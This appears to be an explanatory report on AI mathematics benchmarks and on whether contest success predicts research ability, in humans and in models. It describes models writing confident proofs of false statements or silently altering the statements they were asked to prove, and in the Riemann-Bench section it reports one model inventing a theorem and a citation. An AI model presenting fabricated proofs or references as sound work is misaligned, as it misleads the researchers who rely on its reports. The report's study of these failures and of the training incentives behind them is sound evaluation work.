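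GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest average score of the 11 models on the Refusal set, at 49.5%. Scores on Soohak's hardest well-posed problems rose with model size and computation per question, but Son and colleagues found no such pattern for flawed problems.

### Why training can favour an answer over a refusal

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards good responses. Usually each problem has a known answer, and the program rewards only that answer.

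Suppose that a correct response earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Let u be the chance that a problem is unsolvable, and a the chance that the model answers correctly if it is solvable. Answering then has an expected reward of

(1 − u) × a.

If every training problem is solvable, a model never earns any reward for responding that a problem has no solution. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average.

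Now suppose that the training set includes unsolvable problems and that declining them earns 1. Declining has an expected reward of u, so it is the better choice when

u > a / (1 + a).

For a hard problem with a = 5%, the model should decline once u, the chance of a flaw, exceeds about 5%. With a = 60%, the threshold is 37.5%. To apply the rule, the model has to estimate u from the problem itself, which it never has to do when a solution is guaranteed.

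Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models with this reward. Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. After training on solvable problems alone, the models declined at most 2% of the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, three of the models declined between 73% and 90% of the unanswerable test problems, while the smallest model hardly changed. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by a few points, though on a set of 40 American contest problems the losses ranged from 3 to 10 points.

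This reward gives 0 for declining a solvable problem, the same as for answering it wrongly, so the model has no incentive to admit that it cannot solve such a problem. Researchers also need models to admit this, and BrokenArXiv gives partial credit when they do.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale to score answers to problems with missing information. A model earned 1 point for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for giving a formula in terms of the unknown and 0.3 for declining to answer. It lost 0.3 points for answering with a stated assumption and 1 point for inventing the fact without saying so.

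In their experiment with Qwen3-8B, ordinary training on solvable problems raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest, from 37% to 65%, but lowered its score on 274 flawed problems from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and training used the finer reward, the model scored 51.7 on the flawed problems and still got 64% on the AIME.

Part of that gain comes from scoring the test with the same categories used in training. The results also don't all fit the reward calculation. When Tong and colleagues measured only whether the model declined, ordinary training did not reduce declining on either of the two test sets they used for this comparison. Ordinary training may have left the model able to decline but less likely to ask a useful question or give a conditional answer.

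Training on good examples alone helped less with false theorems. Petrov and colleagues collected about 13,000 suitable responses and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a selection of them, 90% of which correctly handled altered problems. The model's rate of false proofs fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. These training experiments support the incentive as a likely cause, but they all used small models, so they cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra does so much better.

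The same incentive could arise in software. A bug report may be too vague to act on, or it may describe behavior the developers intended. The right response is then to ask a question or change nothing. Every repository-level task in FrontierCode has a known fix, so a coding agent can do well there without questioning a report.

### Do the best contest solvers also handle flawed problems best?

Petrov and colleagues tested the same 11 models on the original problems, and better solvers generally gave fewer false proofs. The rank correlation between solving the originals and not "proving" the false versions is 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. The main exception is DeepSeek-V3.1, which came fifth on the originals and last on the false versions. Without it, the correlation is 0.92.

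The relationship is much weaker in Soohak. A companion set called Soohak-Mini has well-posed problems from olympiad to early graduate level, and the rank correlation between its scores and those on the Refusal set is 0.40. With 11 models, both correlations are imprecise. Four models took part in both studies:

| Model | BrokenMath: original problems solved | BrokenMath: false versions "proved" | Soohak-Mini score | Soohak Refusal: flaws diagnosed |
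|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.3% | 28.5% | 72.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7% | 33.1% | 71.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.4% | 33.5% | 61.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.9% | 64.9% | 56.2% | 2.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was clearly weaker than Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary problems but handled flawed ones about as well. Qwen3-235B did far worse than the other three on flawed problems in both studies, though it scored only five points below GPT-OSS-120B on Soohak-Mini. Handling flawed problems therefore seems to depend partly on something other than the ability to solve sound ones.

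A smaller comparison uses the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where GPT-5.4 scored 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Step 3.5 Flash 45%. On the March edition of BrokenArXiv, they scored 37%, 14% and 7%. The order is the same, but GPT-5.4's nearly perfect olympiad score alone would not lead a reader to expect it to do so badly on false statements.

For newer models, Dekoninck and colleagues have retired the contest tests, largely because leading models score too high on them. The closest comparison is with ArXivMath, their set of well-posed questions from recent papers. In October 2026 the scores were:

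| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon came second on the ordinary questions but last on the false statements, where it scored well below the 66.7% it could have got by always saying it could not solve the problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered far fewer ordinary questions but did better than Gemini on the false statements. So a mathematician cannot infer, even from a strong score on research-level questions, whether a model will claim to have proved something false.

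### Is it fair to ask for a proof of something false?

A request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true. In a contest it always is, so a student is right to look for a proof. One could therefore object that these tests penalize models for following instructions, and that warning them that a problem may be flawed would change the task.

When Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether the problem was provable, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34 percentage points, to about 36%. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 55.5% to 43.7%, and to 32.1% when the model also repeatedly checked and revised its own work. Much of DeepSeek-V3.1's poor result therefore came from accepting the request's premise that the problem could be proved, which a user can correct with one sentence.

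The models still wrote many false proofs when warned, even though the standard instructions had also told them that admitting uncertainty was much better than making incorrect claims. In a separate test on the March edition of BrokenArXiv, Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to decide whether each statement was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 81% of the true statements correctly but only 61% of the false ones, and two other models were also biased towards accepting statements as true.

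Gemini's 61% is still far above the 14% it scored when asked to prove the same false statements, a task where any admission of failure would have earned full marks. It could apparently recognise many of the statements as false when the question raised that possibility, but when asked for proofs, it claimed to have them or altered the statements.

Both versions of the task occur in research. A mathematician who doubts a conjecture can ask whether it is true, and the results with a warning better predict how a model will respond. A mathematician who hasn't noticed a mistake in their lemma will ask for a proof without warning the model. GPT-6 Astra's August responses show that a model can handle this second case.

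## Does success in contests predict how well people do in research or on the job?

People who take an AI system's gold medal as a sign of research or engineering ability are relying on what such medals have meant for humans. In mathematics, olympiad scores do predict later research, although most medallists never become mathematicians. There is much less evidence about programmers. The best-known claim is that contest winners did worse than their colleagues at Google, but the man who made it has since withdrawn it.

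### What became of IMO contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Agarwal and Gaule traced all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000, using each person's score from their last contest. They recorded who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is an honour, and who had won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. They also counted each person's mathematics publications and citations up to 2015.

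The table shows how these outcomes changed with each extra IMO point, after adjusting for the contestant's country and year. Some of the figures come from a longer working paper, Agarwal and Gaulé's *Invisible Geniuses* (2018).

| Outcome | All contestants | Change per extra IMO point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1.0 percentage points |
| Doctorate from a top-ten department | 7% | +0.5 percentage points |
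| Mathematics publications | 3.3 on average | +2.6% |
| Citations | 35 on average | +4.3% |
| Speaker at the International Congress | 1% | +0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. A contestant who scored 27 was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate than one who scored 16, and published about a third more. The percentages for publications and citations are approximate because the economists added one to every count to include people who had published nothing.

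Points on Problems 3 and 6 predicted later achievement better than points on the easier problems.

High scorers more often choose to become mathematicians, which explains part of the relationship. But the score also predicted output among the roughly one thousand contestants who earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each additional point was associated with 2.4% more publications and 4.0% more citations in that group. The figures were 1.7% and 2.8% when Agarwal and Gaulé compared people who competed in the same year and earned doctorates at the same university. The estimates for doctorate holders are the most relevant to AI, since a model does not choose a career.

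A medal might itself help people, for example by getting them into better universities. To test this, the economists compared contestants just above and just below the medal boundaries. In 2000, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. A better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the comparison shows no sign of a large effect. The score seems to predict research because of what the contestants are like, not because of the medal.

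Agarwal and Gaule use the word "talent" for any mixture of innate ability and practice, and their study cannot separate the effects of the two. Their results therefore don't show whether training for contests makes anyone a better researcher, which is the most important question about a model trained on contest problems.

### Medallists and other mathematicians

Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with other mathematicians, using records of 89,068 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. IMO medallists with doctorates published more and received more citations than both the average graduate and graduates of the top ten departments.

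The difference was largest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists with doctorates were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the top ten departments. That ratio is imprecise because the comparison included only 145 gold medallists. In the working paper, their rate of winning was about 3.3 percentage points higher than the rate for graduates without an IMO medal, or about five people.

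Agarwal and Gaulé searched online for all 2,272 medallists in their sample. Only 32% had a doctorate in mathematics, and 24% worked as academic mathematicians. Another 13% were academics in other fields, and 18% worked in industry, mostly in technology or finance. The remaining 46% had no online profile, so their work is unknown.

People who leave mathematics have not necessarily failed at it. International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, a gap as large as the one associated with 15 IMO points. In *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, Yuret traced 2,785 medallists and also found that their careers depended on their home country.

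The job market probably matters too. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?* reports that the share of gold medallists who take doctorates has fallen by about 1 percent a year over the last 15 years. The author's best guess is that technology and finance jobs have become more attractive.

The IMO score alone explains only about 8% of the variation in publications, which is not surprising given how many other things influence a career. The score is useful for predicting averages over large groups, but it predicts little about how much any one contestant will publish.

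### Counting Fields medallists

People often cite famous mathematicians who won IMO medals as evidence of a link between olympiads and research. Agarwal and Gaulé report that IMO medallists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2018. The correct number appears to be 13, and the extra person is probably Pierre-Louis Lions, a 1994 Fields medallist. He competed at the 1973 IMO, but the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for France lists him in 96th place, with 9 points and no medal.

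Of the 34 people who won the Fields Medal from 1994 to 2026, 15 had won an IMO medal, and 12 of those 15 had won gold. Scientific American's *Ukrainian Mathematician Becomes Second Woman to Win Prestigious Fields Medal* (2022) lists the four winners in 2022, none of whom had an IMO medal. Two of the four winners in 2026 had one. According to the IMO (2026), Yu Deng won gold in 2006, and Jacob Tsimerman won gold in 2003 and, with a perfect score, in 2004.

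IMO medallists are heavily over-represented among Fields medallists. Of the 34 Fields medallists counted, 15 had IMO medals, while only 665 of the 89,068 doctoral graduates, or 0.7%, were medallists from the 1981–2000 contests. The comparison with graduates is needed because, if nearly half of all research mathematicians had IMO medals, we would expect about 15 out of 34 by chance.

The count also does not measure how likely a medallist is to succeed. In Agarwal and Gaulé's sample, only about 0.4% of IMO medallists later won a Fields Medal. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) counted the winners of 126 major prizes in mathematics, science and engineering from 2010 to 2023. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 alumni of Caltech, which had the highest rate among the leading universities they examined.

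IMO contestants won only 12.6% of the mathematics prizes in that study. One reason is that many winners of other prizes are older and grew up when far fewer countries took part in the IMO. Agarwal and colleagues also note that the Fields Medal's age limit of 40 may favour people who show early promise, as school contests do. Judging by Fields Medals alone therefore probably leads to an overestimate of how many leading mathematicians come from olympiads.

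### Peter Norvig's remark about programmers

In a talk called *How Computers Learn*, Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said the company had used machine learning to study its hiring. He was surprised to learn that winning programming contests was a negative factor for performance on the job. A 2015 blog post, *Being good at programming competitions correlates negatively with being good on the job*, helped spread the remark. It also reports his explanation that contest winners are used to producing solutions fast, while the job rewards people who work more slowly and make sure things are right.

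Norvig later apologised online for the confusion. He wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set but went away when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations, "about which you can make up a story". For example, if a company tests 100 characteristics unrelated to performance, about five will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

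Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, argues in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) that the original finding had other weaknesses. He says that Google's model recorded only whether employees had taken part in contests, so the winner of a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost in an easy regional round.

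He adds that the model was not suited to judging one characteristic at a time. A model he once worked on to predict clicks on advertisements gave a negative score when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany, possibly because a separate feature, for German users seeing German words, already had a large positive score. Similarly, a negative score for contests could have offset a positive score for something that contestants tend to have in common.

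Norvig's correction removes the evidence that contest winners do worse at Google, but it doesn't show that they do better or equally well. Nobody seems to have published a study comparable to Agarwal and Gaule's study of mathematicians that relates programmers' contest ratings to their performance at work.

The closest data are about research. Agarwal and colleagues found that 46% of the top 100 contestants at the 2000 informatics olympiad (IOI) earned a doctorate, compared with 65% at that year's IMO. Past IOI contestants had won ten of the major prizes in the study. These figures don't measure how well former contestants maintain a large codebase.

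### How hiring can create a negative correlation

Hiring alone can produce a negative correlation between contest skill and job performance among employees, so even if the correlation at Google had persisted, it would not have shown that contest skill makes people worse engineers.

Suppose that half of all applicants have contest skill and half have the other skills an engineer needs, such as testing and reading other people's code. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that knowing whether an applicant has one says nothing about the other. A firm hires everyone who has at least one of them. Out of 100 applicants, it makes these decisions:

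| | Has other engineering skill | Lacks other engineering skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Has contest skill** | 25 hired | 25 hired |
| **Lacks contest skill** | 25 hired | 25 rejected |

The firm rejected applicants who had neither skill, so every employee without contest skill has the other skill. Of the 50 employees with contest skill, only 25 have the other skill. The two skills were uncorrelated among applicants, but among employees their correlation is −0.5.

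Whether employees with contest skill also perform worse depends on how useful that skill is at work. Suppose the other skill adds 1 point to an employee's performance and contest skill adds w points. Employees with contest skill average w + 0.5 points, and those without it average 1 point. So employees with contest skill do worse on average if w is less than 0.5.

With w = 0.3, employees with contest skill average 0.8 points, while those without it average 1. Among applicants, those with contest skill average 0.8 points and those without it average 0.5. Contest skill therefore predicts worse performance among employees, even though it always improves performance and predicts better performance among applicants.

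In this example, the firm mistakenly treated contest skill as equal to the other skill, when it was worth only a third as much. Furrow believes that Google did something similar in the early 2000s. The company hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result. He compares this to a basketball team that hires half its players through scouts and the other half from a list of the country's highest jumpers. The best jumpers on that team would be its worst players, even though jumping helps in basketball.

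Norvig has described another pattern at Google that probably has the same cause. *Interviewing* (2010) quotes him as saying that one of the best indicators of later success was getting the worst possible score from one interviewer. An applicant with that score would normally have little chance of being hired, so those Google hired anyway must have been impressive in some other way.

The effect depends on who is being compared. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) points out that it could not produce a negative correlation in the whole population, because most people cannot program at all. It could, however, affect comparisons of AI models. If companies release only models that are excellent at either contests or practical coding, the two abilities may appear negatively correlated among released models even if they are unrelated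 or mildly related in general.

### Why correlations weaken among the best

Selection can also hide a relationship without reversing it. If a comparison includes only people with similar contest skill, their small differences in skill cannot explain much of the difference in their work. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height matters a great deal for basketball ability in the general population, but it predicts less among professionals because nearly all of them are tall.

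A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation in the full group, and let u be the standard deviation of contest skill in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in the full group. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and selection is on contest skill alone, the correlation in the selected group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

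IMO contestants are a highly selected group. In the United States, pupils have to get through two rounds of exams to be among the roughly 500 who take the national olympiad, and only six of them make the team. The 8% of variation that IMO scores explain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If contest skill varies a third as much among contestants as among all keen young mathematicians, a correlation of 0.66 in the larger group would shrink to 0.28 among contestants. Nobody has measured that ratio, and publication counts don't follow a straight line, so 0.66 is only an illustration. Still, a weak correlation among IMO contestants could be consistent with a strong one among mathematics students in general.

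Google reported in 2013 that grades and test scores did not predict how well its employees performed, except slightly for new graduates. Range restriction may also explain this finding, since Google had long asked applicants for their grades and the people it hired probably had similarly good ones.

Range restriction on contest skill alone cannot make a positive correlation negative, as hiring on several strengths can, but it can still make the ranking at the top unreliable. *Why the tails come apart* gives an example from baseball, where the speed of a ball leaving the pitcher's hand correlates closely with its speed across the plate, but the fastest balls by one measure are not the fastest by the other. Similarly, the winner of a contest need not be the best researcher among the contestants, even if contest skill and research ability are closely related.

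The same applies to the leading AI models. Their IMO scores are now too close together to predict much, even if scores are predictive across all models.

### Does the human pattern apply to AI models?

A medal won by a person suggests curiosity and persistence as well as skill at contest problems, because medallists have usually chosen to spend years on mathematics in their free time. They have also learned quickly, since all of them are under 20. Curiosity, persistence and quick learning are useful in research too, and may account for much of the correlation that Agarwal and Gaule found.

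A model may instead reach the same score by training on far more contest problems than any person could attempt. NVIDIA's IOI model, for example, had extra training on past contest problems, so its score is not evidence of curiosity or of learning quickly from a few examples.

The technical term for this concern is a lack of measurement invariance. A test is measurement-invariant across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

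P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

If this fails, the same score can mean different things in the two groups. Suppose a contest score is the sum of general problem-solving ability and familiarity with contest problems. A student and a model might both score 40, with 30 of the student's points coming from ability but only 10 of the model's. The student would probably do better on a research-level problem that looks nothing like a contest problem.

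Agarwal and Gaule faced the same issue when comparing groups of people. Contestants from poorer countries might have trained harder for the IMO, in which case they would have less underlying ability than others with the same score. The economists had no direct measure of training, but contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to have competed more than once, which suggests that they had less practice.

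Among contestants who earned doctorates, most differences in publications between richer and poorer countries were also not statistically significant. The scores therefore probably measured much the same ability in both groups, and opportunity explains much of the difference in careers. A score can measure the same thing in two groups and still predict different outcomes, so the different conditions under which models and people work do not by themselves prove that a score measures something different in each.

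The pattern of problems solved is more direct evidence of whether a contest measures the same ability in models as in people. If it does, problems that are easy for people should also be easy for models with similar total scores. This was not true of the public models that failed the easiest problem of the 2025 IMO, or of OpenAI's system at AtCoder. These results suggest that at least some of these contests measure a different mixture of skills in models than in people.

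Training for contests doesn't necessarily make a model's scores overstate what it can do elsewhere, since people train for contests too and their scores still predict how well they do in research. Models also know far more of the research literature than teenage contestants do. A model might therefore do better or worse at research than a student with the same score.

Researchers have to test models to find out whether contest scores predict how well models do at research or software engineering. They can give research-level problems or repository-level tasks to models with different contest scores and check whether the higher-scoring models do better. To find out whether a given score means the same in models as in people, they also need people to attempt the same tasks, as teams did for the Soohak benchmark.

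## Do models that win olympiads also do well on research-level mathematics tests?

The models that do best in olympiads now also do well on research-level mathematics tests, although similar scores on those tests came up to a year and a half later. A gold-level olympiad score alone does not guarantee good results on these tests. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have models that score at gold level, but in October 2026 newer models from these companies correctly answered fewer than half of the questions in ArXivMath, the MathArena set drawn from recent papers.

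On every test compared here, the setters already know the answers, so solvers can count on an answer existing, as in a contest. The tests differ in where their problems come from, how hard they are, and whether anyone reads the reasoning.

### From 5% to 98% on FrontierMath

The main FrontierMath benchmark, which is separate from Epoch AI's open problems of the same name, consists of original problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret. More than 60 mathematicians helped to create it in 2024, because models were getting too good at older tests. It has four tiers, which the Chinese technology site QbitAI describes in 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026):

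- **Tier 1** is about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, but allows more advanced tools.
- **Tier 2** is at the level of graduate courses.
- **Tier 3** resembles the exploratory problems that people meet early in a doctorate.
- **Tier 4**, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, comes mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question.

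At first, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems in the original three tiers. After seeing some of the problems, Terence Tao thought AI might take several years to solve those in Tier 3. Epoch AI later wrote that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades.

When Tier 4 came out, the best score was about 5%. The longform.social article *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% in January 2026. A Google research system then reached 48%. After Epoch AI revised the test in June, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September, fourteen months after the prediction that models would need decades for these problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem no earlier model had solved.

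Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, out of an original 50. Before June, a model could therefore have lost points on up to 19 problems because the problems themselves were flawed. The revised tier has 43 problems, of which 41 are private, so a score of 97.6% means missing one private problem.

Epoch AI grades only the final answer. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. It gets 1 point if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

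This method can reward a lucky guess. Suppose someone marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line. Two points divide the circle into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. A solver who assumes that each new point doubles the number of regions would get full marks on a question about five points, but the assumption is false because six points give at most 31 regions.

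When Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three of its problems, relying on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

Models can also find shortcuts in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not have in mind, or that at least let the model skip much of the intended work. Mathematicians use old papers this way too, so this is a legitimate research skill, but it makes the problem easier than it looks.

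A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Before the June revision, this part included 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Garry's List, an investor's website. OpenAI's scores alone would therefore be weak evidence, but Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and its developer, Anthropic, has no such access.

High scores on Tier 4 do not carry over to unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra scored 3% on 68 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, and four other models scored 0%.

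### "Research-level" covers a wide range of difficulty

Research papers contain many results that are easier to find than the answer to an olympiad problem. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) turns theorems from ordinary papers into questions. One theorem gives a formula for the number of triangles in a certain family of networks. The model reads the paper up to the theorem and has to supply the formula.

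Zhang and colleagues built RealMath only from theorems with a single exact answer. In a batch of about 4,000 papers, their software found 14,747 theorems, of which 407 (fewer than 3%) qualified. It then discarded questions that were trivial or gave the answer away, leaving 280. RealMath therefore excludes most of what mathematicians prove, including inequalities, statements that something exists, and any result whose interest lies in the proof.

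OpenAI's o3 answered 49.1% of the 633 questions from mathematics papers. A few months later, no publicly available model reached 40% on the 2025 IMO. The percentages are not directly comparable, since the IMO requires proofs, but they show that a question from research is not necessarily hard.

Accuracy also varied widely with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions by how well older, weaker models did on them, and o3 answered 97.5% of the easy questions, 81.4% of the medium ones and 27.9% of the hard ones. Some of the questions came from 2022 papers, which the models may have read in training. ArXivMath avoids much of this problem by using newer papers, and the best models now do well on it.

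At the other extreme, *RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, April 2026) is a private set of 25 problems from the data company Surge AI. Professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with doctorates took the problems from their own research, and had often needed weeks to solve one. Two other experts then had to solve each problem without seeing the author's solution.

Models could search the internet, run code and use as much computation as they wanted. Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times per problem and calculated the share of correct answers:

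| Model | Riemann-Bench score, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% |

With only 25 problems, a score of 6% could mean that a model always solved one problem, solved another half the time and never solved the other 23.

One of the problems is to count the algebraic structures of a certain kind that satisfy three conditions. An expert estimated that solving it would take 40 to 50 hours. A model replaced the theory in the question with a different one that did not apply, then invented a theorem and a reference to support it. Its answer, 2²⁹⁹, was far too large.

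Garre and colleagues contrast these scores with the near-perfect AIME scores of models from the same generation, and conclude that research-level mathematics "remains beyond current model capabilities". That claim is now out of date, because within six months of its publication models had nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4 and had written correct proofs for most of a set of unpublished research problems.

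The contrast with the AIME is also less informative than it looks. The AIME is an early round of the contest that leads to the IMO, while Riemann-Bench contains problems that occupied specialists for weeks. That difference in difficulty alone could explain why a model does well on the AIME and badly on Riemann-Bench. Showing that research problems need a different ability would require comparing them with contest problems of similar difficulty.

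### When models have to write the proof

Short-answer tests leave out proof, which is most of what mathematicians do. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) asks models to prove 300 statements from papers at the three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. For each statement, the model gets the definitions and earlier results it needs, in at most 10,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and may not look anything up.

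The difficulty of a task depends on how much help the model gets. Suppose a paper proves Theorem T from Lemma C, and Lemma C from Lemmas A and B. In the easiest version, the model can use all three lemmas. If the setters remove Lemma C, the model has to work out that such a lemma would help, and prove it too. This tests a part of research that most contests lack, though the model is still told that the theorem is true.

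A small Google model compares each proof with the published one in four separate checks, at least three of which must accept the proof. This grader agreed with human experts on more than 90% of the proofs they had marked. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to distinguish a score of 95% from a perfect one.

GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68% of the statements, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think 52%, Claude Opus 5 about 33% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 in Anthropic's run of the 2026 IMO, but on 162 of the 300 tasks here it used up its limit of 128,000 tokens before giving an answer. It proved about 98 of the other 138 statements, or 71%. Those were probably the easier ones, so 71% overstates its ability, but the 33% score is low mostly because of the token limit.

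Paparas and colleagues also tested Colosseum, a Google system that tries several strategies, splits a statement into smaller ones and assembles a proof. Using either of two Gemini models, Colosseum proved about 55% of the statements. Having one model criticise the other's proof, and using its verdicts to choose between the two, raised the score to 71%, close to the 72.3% that a perfect choice would have given. The Gemini models judged their own proofs poorly but each other's well, which suggests that some of the failures came from undetected mistakes.

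The paper suggests that current models face "fundamental limitations" in long arguments, because their scores seem to have reached a ceiling, but scores between 30% and 71% are weak evidence of one. TCS-Bench also uses published papers, some from 2020, so models may have seen some of the proofs in training.

### First Proof and the mathematicians' verdicts

A group of mathematicians started a project called First Proof to test models on questions whose answers they could not have memorised, and to have people judge the proofs. In February 2026 they posted ten questions that had come up in their own research, along with encrypted answers they had never published. *First Proof* (2026) criticises contest problems as "an artificial domain", but acknowledges that its own questions cover only the last stage of research, when the question and the framework for answering it are already clear.

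Anyone could try the ten problems for a week. OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had initially counted a sixth, for problem 2, but changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians commented on it. According to Harvard FAS, AI systems together solved at least six of the problems.

The organisers could not say exactly how well AI had done, because some answers were almost impossible to check and others may have involved human help. Some outside submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations between mathematicians and models. One mathematician told Scientific American that the correct solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas mathematicians are trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century.

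For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers four of them: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams built on public models. Each run could last up to 24 hours. Gilbert explains in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the grades resembled a journal's decisions, from acceptance without changes to outright rejection, and that proofs also had to cite their sources properly.

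The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. Scientific American called this a C– and described the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants. Across all four systems, seven problems received at least one proof that the referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Some of the researchers who wrote the survey had built one of the systems.

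The third batch came out in October 2026, with thirty experts as referees. The contributors had complete, unpublished solutions of up to twelve pages. A wrong proof could now lose points, while a blank answer, or one that admitted it was partial, scored zero for correctness. The penalty discourages bluffing, which matters because referees have to spend time on every wrong proof.

The results appear in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026):

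| System | Correct proofs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (uses Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize (uses open-weight models) | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra's 7 out of 10 is lower than its 97.6% on FrontierMath. Ten problems are too few for a precise comparison, but a lower score is unsurprising when referees read the whole proof.

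The survey warns against combining the batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the rise from six or seven correct proofs to nine does not measure how much AI improved between June and October. Still, by October an AI system could prove most of a set of unpublished results that research mathematicians had needed for their own work.

### Olympiad students against research mathematicians

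An experiment with human teams suggests that research-level problems can still reward contest skill if the test resembles a contest. The Soohak benchmark includes a Challenge set of 340 problems, written mostly by professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Some based questions on their recent work. Others combined results from several specialised papers, because models had become too good at finding answers in a single paper. A problem often took a day or more to write, and Son and colleagues paid up to $3,623 for each one.

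The researchers gave 79 problems, 30 from the Challenge set and 49 from a calibration set, to five teams of five people. The teams had four and a half hours and could use computers, algebra software and the internet, but no AI. As with the models, only the final answer counted.

- **Mathematics students with olympiad experience**, including an IMO silver medallist, attempted 38 problems and solved 30. This was the best result of any team.
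- **Mathematics students with stronger olympiad records**, including two IMO gold medallists, attempted 44 and solved 25.
- **Research mathematicians and computer scientists**, all with doctorates, scored lower than both of these teams.
- **Computer science students with olympiad experience** also did worse than the two teams of mathematics students, despite having won many olympiad awards.
- **Mathematics students with more of a programming background** made up the remaining team.

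At least one team solved each of 40 problems, or 50.6% of the total. Gemini 3 Pro solved 48 on its own.

Son and colleagues call the researchers' low score a "task-format mismatch, not an ability gap". They argue that the time limit favoured people who look for short solutions, and that the wide range of topics made deep knowledge of one field less useful.

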